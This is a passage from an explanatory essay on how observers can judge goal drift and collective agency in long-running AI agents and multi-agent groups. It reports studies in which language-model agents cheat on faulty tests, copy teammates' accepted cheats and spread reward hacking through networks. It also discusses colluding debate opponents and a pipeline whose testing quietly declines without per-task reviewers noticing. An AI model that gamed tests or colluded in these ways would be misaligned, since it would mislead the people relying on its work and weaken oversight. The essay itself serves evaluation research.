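A success on a long task shows that the agent stayed on course, or at least returned to the task in time to finish it. A failure is harder to interpret. An observer would have to read the record to find out whether the agent tried and failed, gave up, or started doing something else.

### From an hour to a week

The drift experiments covered long simulated periods, but none took as long as a week to run. The fund's run covered 64 quarters, or 16 years, but its record was just over 90,000 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce in half an hour. An observer should therefore report tokens and actions as well as hours.

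Suppose an agent has the same small chance of abandoning its goal for good in every hour. For the agent to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a week (168 hours), the hourly risk must be no more than about 0.06 percent. A hundred one-hour runs without a failure cannot show this, because at the 95 percent confidence level they are compatible with an hourly risk of almost 3 percent, which would leave the agent less than a 1 percent chance of lasting the week. The observer would need about 4,800 one-hour runs without a failure, and even those would be enough only if the hundredth hour is no riskier than the first. The drift experiments give reason to doubt that, since most models did worse after a longer first phase. Twenty-nine week-long runs without a failure would take about as many hours and would not require assuming that the risk stays constant.

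An agent that corrects itself can do much better. If it has a 1 percent chance of straying in each hour it is on course, and a 50 percent chance of returning in each hour it is off course, it will be off course only about 2 percent of the time, however long it runs. Hägele and colleagues note that variance tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it. Over a week, an agent's ability to recover may therefore matter more than how often it strays.

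A week's work may also produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the agent may have to rely on notes or summaries to keep track of its goal. If the notes omit the goal, the model might follow them perfectly while the agent as a whole moves away from its original goal. The observer has to decide whether the notes are part of the agent, and should keep copies of them to see where a change began.

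An observer who has only a few long runs can learn more by disturbing them than by waiting for a failure. They could insert a short stretch of work toward the wrong goal on the first, third and seventh days, much as Menon and colleagues gave their models a fund that had gone astray. They could then count the actions the agent takes to return to its original goal. If it needs 10 actions on the first day and 200 on the seventh, it is becoming less able to return to that goal, even though it has recovered every time.

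## Judging groups of AI agents

A company may split one job among several AI agents. One plans the work, another writes code, a third tests it, and all of them share notes. An observer who has judged each agent separately still has to find out whether the group steers toward a result that no member pursues, or only appears to.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use termites to illustrate collective agency. It might be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony can predict its behavior well. In their hypothetical AI example, moderation bots on a social network each try to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, and together they shift users' political views. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *From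 AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that highly capable agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose motives differ from their members', as List and Pettit argue can happen with groups of people.

A bad collective result is not enough to show that a group has a goal. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents, each acting rationally for its own user, can produce poor results for everyone. Like the supermarket's traffic jam, such a result may be a side effect that no agent would restore if it disappeared.

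### When one decision-maker can stand in for several

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a *collective agent* when a simpler model with one rational decision-maker predicts what the group will do, both ordinarily and under interventions. To check this, an observer can make a change in the detailed model of the group, work out what happens, and translate the result into the simpler model's terms. The observer can then compare this with the result of translating the change first and using the simpler model to predict what happens. If both methods give the same probabilities for every change the observer wants to cover, the simpler model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one.

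Their main example is the actor-critic system. Kenton and colleagues had described it both as two agents and as a single agent, but had not proved that the single-agent description was valid. Neither part tries to maximize the reward itself, since the critic aims only to predict the reward accurately and the actor aims only to choose the action that the critic rates highest.

Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button. The left button turns on a lamp with probability 0.2 and the right one with probability 0.7. At first a reward follows with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. An experimenter then swaps these two probabilities:

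| | Critic's rating of left | Critic's rating of right | Actor presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on usually brings a reward | 0.26 | 0.66 | Right |
| Lamp off usually brings a reward | 0.74 | 0.34 | Left |

A single agent that wanted the reward would press the same buttons. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in this kind of system, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction, and the agent's goal in it is the reward.

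But the one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If the experimenter froze the critic's ratings before swapping the probabilities, the actor would keep pressing the right button and usually miss the reward. Whether the whole system "maximizes reward" therefore depends on which interventions the observer includes.

The judgment also depends on how long the observer waits. The proof applies to a system that has settled, but a real critic takes time to learn. If each trial closed a tenth of the gap between the critic's ratings and the correct ones, the actor would switch buttons after seven trials. An observer who reversed the swap after five trials would conclude that the system does not adapt.

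By this definition, two agents with the same goal may fail to form a collective agent, even though an actor and a critic with different goals do form one. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both receive 2 points if they both choose right, 1 point if they both choose left, and nothing if they differ. If both start on the left, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there, whereas a single decision-maker controlling both choices would always pick right. If each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice, both choose right, and the pair then counts as a collective agent.

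### Conditions that rule out a group agent

An auditor may want to show that a group is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. It applies to valid abstractions in which every change to the simpler model corresponds to some possible change in the real system, and it has two conditions:

1. The simpler description keeps every distinction among the things that the group's decision directly responds to.
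2. Every component that contributes to the decision follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system.

If both hold, the group's own rule for choosing never changes. A *non-trivial agent* is one whose rule differs between at least two situations, so the group is not one. "Non-trivial" excludes empty cases, such as a goal that gives every outcome the same value.

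The first condition is easy to break by accident. If a record lumps easy and hard requests together, a group with a fixed rule can seem to change its rule when the mix of requests changes. Passing this check also does not show that a group is harmless or lacks goals in the cybernetic sense, since a group of thermostats could satisfy both conditions and still steer a building toward 20°C.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using such results to check safety methods based on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate fails if the opponents collude and in effect become a single agent with a different aim.

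### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Exact abstractions are probably rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how nearly a group acts like one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each citizen gains from the country's own pollution, *q*, up to a point, and loses from the world's total pollution, *Q*:

utility = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

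The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. In the detailed model, the citizens' votes determine how much each country pollutes. The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with one agent that has a utility function of the same form. The researchers made citizens less keen on pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate them into changes in the countries' goals. They then tested the predictions on 500 more:

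| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Payments make honesty pay, and the level with the highest total utility wins | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

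These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the baseline assumes that interventions have no effect. A simple formula relating the average intervention to pollution might also have beaten it. The VCG result was certain in advance, apart from fitting errors, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the simpler model assumes. Median voting is more informative, because a country using it was not guaranteed to fit the model.

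The random dictator result depends on how long the observer watches. In any single vote, each country acts on one citizen's consistent preferences, so an observer who saw only that vote could reasonably call the country an agent. Over many votes, the dictator keeps changing, and no single goal predicts the next decision.

The simulation shows that the same thousand individuals can act much like five agents under one rule but not under another, so an observer of an AI group should examine how the group combines its members' outputs as well as the members themselves. However, the simulation contains no AI systems, and its citizens have known preferences and respond to them perfectly, which nobody can assume of language models. It also provides no evidence about how often AI groups become collective agents.

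### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for organization in groups of language models. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They did not see one another's guesses or know the group's size.

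Agents who all reason alike may never succeed. Suppose ten agents each choose a whole number, the total must be 163, and everyone starts at 25 and keeps halving the remaining range. Their totals are 250, 120, 180, 150, 160 and 170. They can never hit 163 because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. The group needs a split such as seven agents choosing 16 and three choosing 17, but nobody can tell them who should choose which.

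Riedl compared three prompts, testing each on 200 groups. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement it.

To measure organization, Riedl used *synergy*, the information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, seeing one coin reveals nothing about whether they match, while seeing both settles it. One of the scores is

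*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess adjusted for the target, and *I* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when the observer adds up what each reveals separately.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
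|---|---|---|---|
| Typical value of *S* above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with weaker evidence |
| Any three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Groups with lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Riedl concludes that the third prompt turns a collection of agents into an integrated group. The second row is the best evidence for this. But sets of three agents predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, so the coordination seems fairly simple. The prompts also made no significant difference to how often groups found the number.

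The evidence for synergy is less secure. Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups had a significant value of *S*, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance, so the conclusion rests on pooling many groups. Results on a second measure, synergy between pairs of agents, changed with the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends over time, groups with the first two prompts showed synergy and those with the third did not. In a comparison with agents that merely halve the range, also at three levels, only groups with the third prompt showed synergy.

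Even a firm finding of synergy would not show that a group has a goal, since two coins can have synergy without having a goal. Every agent in Riedl's groups was also told to help reach the number, so any goal the group had was one its members already shared.

A group can also work well together without outperforming an individual. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by that of the best single agent with the same budget, so that a ratio above 1 shows a gain from collaboration and not just from extra computing. A single agent that could guess the total directly would need at most nine guesses to search from 0 to 500, so even a well-coordinated group might score below 1.

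### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also come to act alike by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which in most conditions was labeled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

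| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates, when working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one.

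Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

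Cheating spread through the first network along the links between agents, much as flu spreads through contact between schoolchildren. The rule "copy working code that a neighbor has used" predicts this spread without assuming a group goal, so an observer who saw the network fill with cheaters doesn't need to suppose that it was trying to beat the test.

Results on new problems also suggest that the habit belonged mainly to individual agents. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 percent.

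Some of the behavior may reflect a goal that each agent has separately, to get its work accepted. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had nobody to copy. Agents on a team with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. But the goal of acceptance cannot explain all of the behavior, because about a third of agents copied cheats that the reviewer had almost always rejected. Vaid notes that the record also gives agents a method that works.

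This doesn't rule out a group goal, because the experiments gave the groups little opportunity to show one. Two warnings from honest agents cut cheating from 61 of 80 agents to 2. A group with the goal of cheating might have resisted, but the warnings were not a disturbance test, because they gave agents a reason to stop rather than an obstacle to get around. An experimenter could create an obstacle by splitting the cheat between two agents, so that one has to find the answer the faulty test expects and another has to insert it, and then removing the first agent. If the others took over its part, and found another way to do so when the experimenter blocked the first, the group would be steering toward the cheat. If the cheating stopped, copying would be the better explanation.

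### One pipeline at three grains

The figures in this example are invented. A company uses a planner, a coder, a tester and a shared memory to fix faults in its accounting software. The group handles 200 tasks a month. For each task, the planner adapts an earlier plan from the memory. Every plan includes a list of tests. The coder carries out the plan, the tester runs the listed tests, and the memory saves the plan if the code passes the first time.

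When looking at single messages, the observer might delete one of the tester's reports and see the coder request another. A retry rule in the software predicts this just as well as the goal of protecting the group's work, and the requests stop when the observer turns that rule off. When looking at whole tasks, the observer can break the code halfway through and watch the coder repair it until it passes. The goal "pass the listed tests", which the company assigned, predicts this well.

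Behavior over months is harder to judge. Suppose first that the company has switched off saving, so that nothing carries over from one task to the next. Throughout the year, the agents' code passes the first time on 90 percent of easy requests and 40 percent of hard ones. The share of easy requests grows from 40 percent in January to 90 percent in June, so the overall pass rate rises from 60 to 85 percent. A manager who lumps the requests together wrongly suspects that the agents have learned to get around the tester. Lumping them together breaks the first condition of Jørgensen and colleagues' result. The manager could discover the mistake by running January's requests again in June, when 60 percent would still pass.

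Now suppose saving is on and the mix of requests stays the same. If each test has a 3 percent chance of failing at the first attempt, a plan with 20 tests passes 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰) and a plan with 8 tests passes 78 percent of the time. The memory therefore fills with plans with short test lists. The average falls from 20 tests in January to about 8 in June, where it levels off because the tester sends back any plan with fewer than five.

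A reviewer who checks the tasks one at a time will miss the decline in testing. The coder follows every plan, and the tester reports honestly. The planner lengthens lists as often as it shortens them, so the goal "reduce testing" gets a MEG score of 0 for its edits. Testing declines because of which plans the memory saves. Looking inside the planner might not help either, since Hammond and colleagues warn that methods for finding one agent's goals may not work for groups.

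To run the disturbance test, the observer restores January's copy of the memory. Suppose the average list returns to 20 tests, then shrinks to 16, 13.3 and 11.6 after one, two and three months. The excess over 8 falls by a third each month, which gives a correction time of about two and a half months. In the first week the average falls by only about 1.2 tests. If lists typically vary by 4 tests from task to task, weekly averages differ by about 0.8 by chance, so a week is too short to detect the decline reliably. The observer then restores the old memory again with saving switched off. If the lists stay at 20, the decline depends on the memory.

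For the adaptation test, the company sets its release system to reject half of all code whose plan lists fewer than 12 tests, and the memory records these rejections as failures. A plan with 8 tests now succeeds 39 percent of the time, and one with 12 tests succeeds 69 percent of the time. If the average number of tests per plan climbs toward 12 over the following months, short lists were a means of getting code accepted. The memory and the planner would then work together much like a critic and an actor, because the memory records what succeeded and the planner follows that record, so the pair favors whatever gets accepted.

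| Test | Messages | Tasks | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Replaces a lost report because of a retry rule | Repairs broken code | Returns to short test lists |
| Prediction | Fixed rules are enough | "Pass the listed tests" predicts well | "Get plans accepted" predicts well, but so does "reuse plans that passed" |
| Adaptation | None | Tries another repair if the first stops working | Lengthens the lists when short ones fail |

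Whether the pipeline counts as an agent over months depends on the definition. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) require an agent to act toward an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. In their view, a thermostat does not meet these requirements. The pipeline adapts, but it probably does not represent the effect of short lists, because the memory contains successful plans but no comparison of why they succeeded.

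Whether Jørgensen and colleagues' result applies also depends on how the observer describes the memory. If the observer treats its contents as an input and records them in full, every component follows a fixed rule, so the pipeline is not a non-trivial agent. If the contents count as part of the pipeline's own rule, that rule changes with its consequences, and the result does not apply. Under both descriptions, the test lists shrink and the company has the same reason to restore them.

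Each test needs its own records and interventions:

| Test | Logs to keep | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Every plan's test list, with the time, and regular copies of the memory | Restore an old copy, then repeat with saving switched off |
| Prediction | Each request and its difficulty, the plans available, the one the planner chose, and the result | Run old requests again with the current memory |
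| Adaptation | First-time results and the reason for each rejection | Make short lists fail for several months, then repeat with the memory frozen |

The correction time is about 500 tasks, which takes months in this example only because the company completes 200 tasks a month. A pipeline that completed 10,000 tasks a month would get through 500 in a day and a half. An auditor who restored the old memory and returned a week later would find the lists almost back at 8, with no record of the decline. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. An observer of a group of agents should therefore set the sampling interval by the number of tasks completed, not by the calendar.
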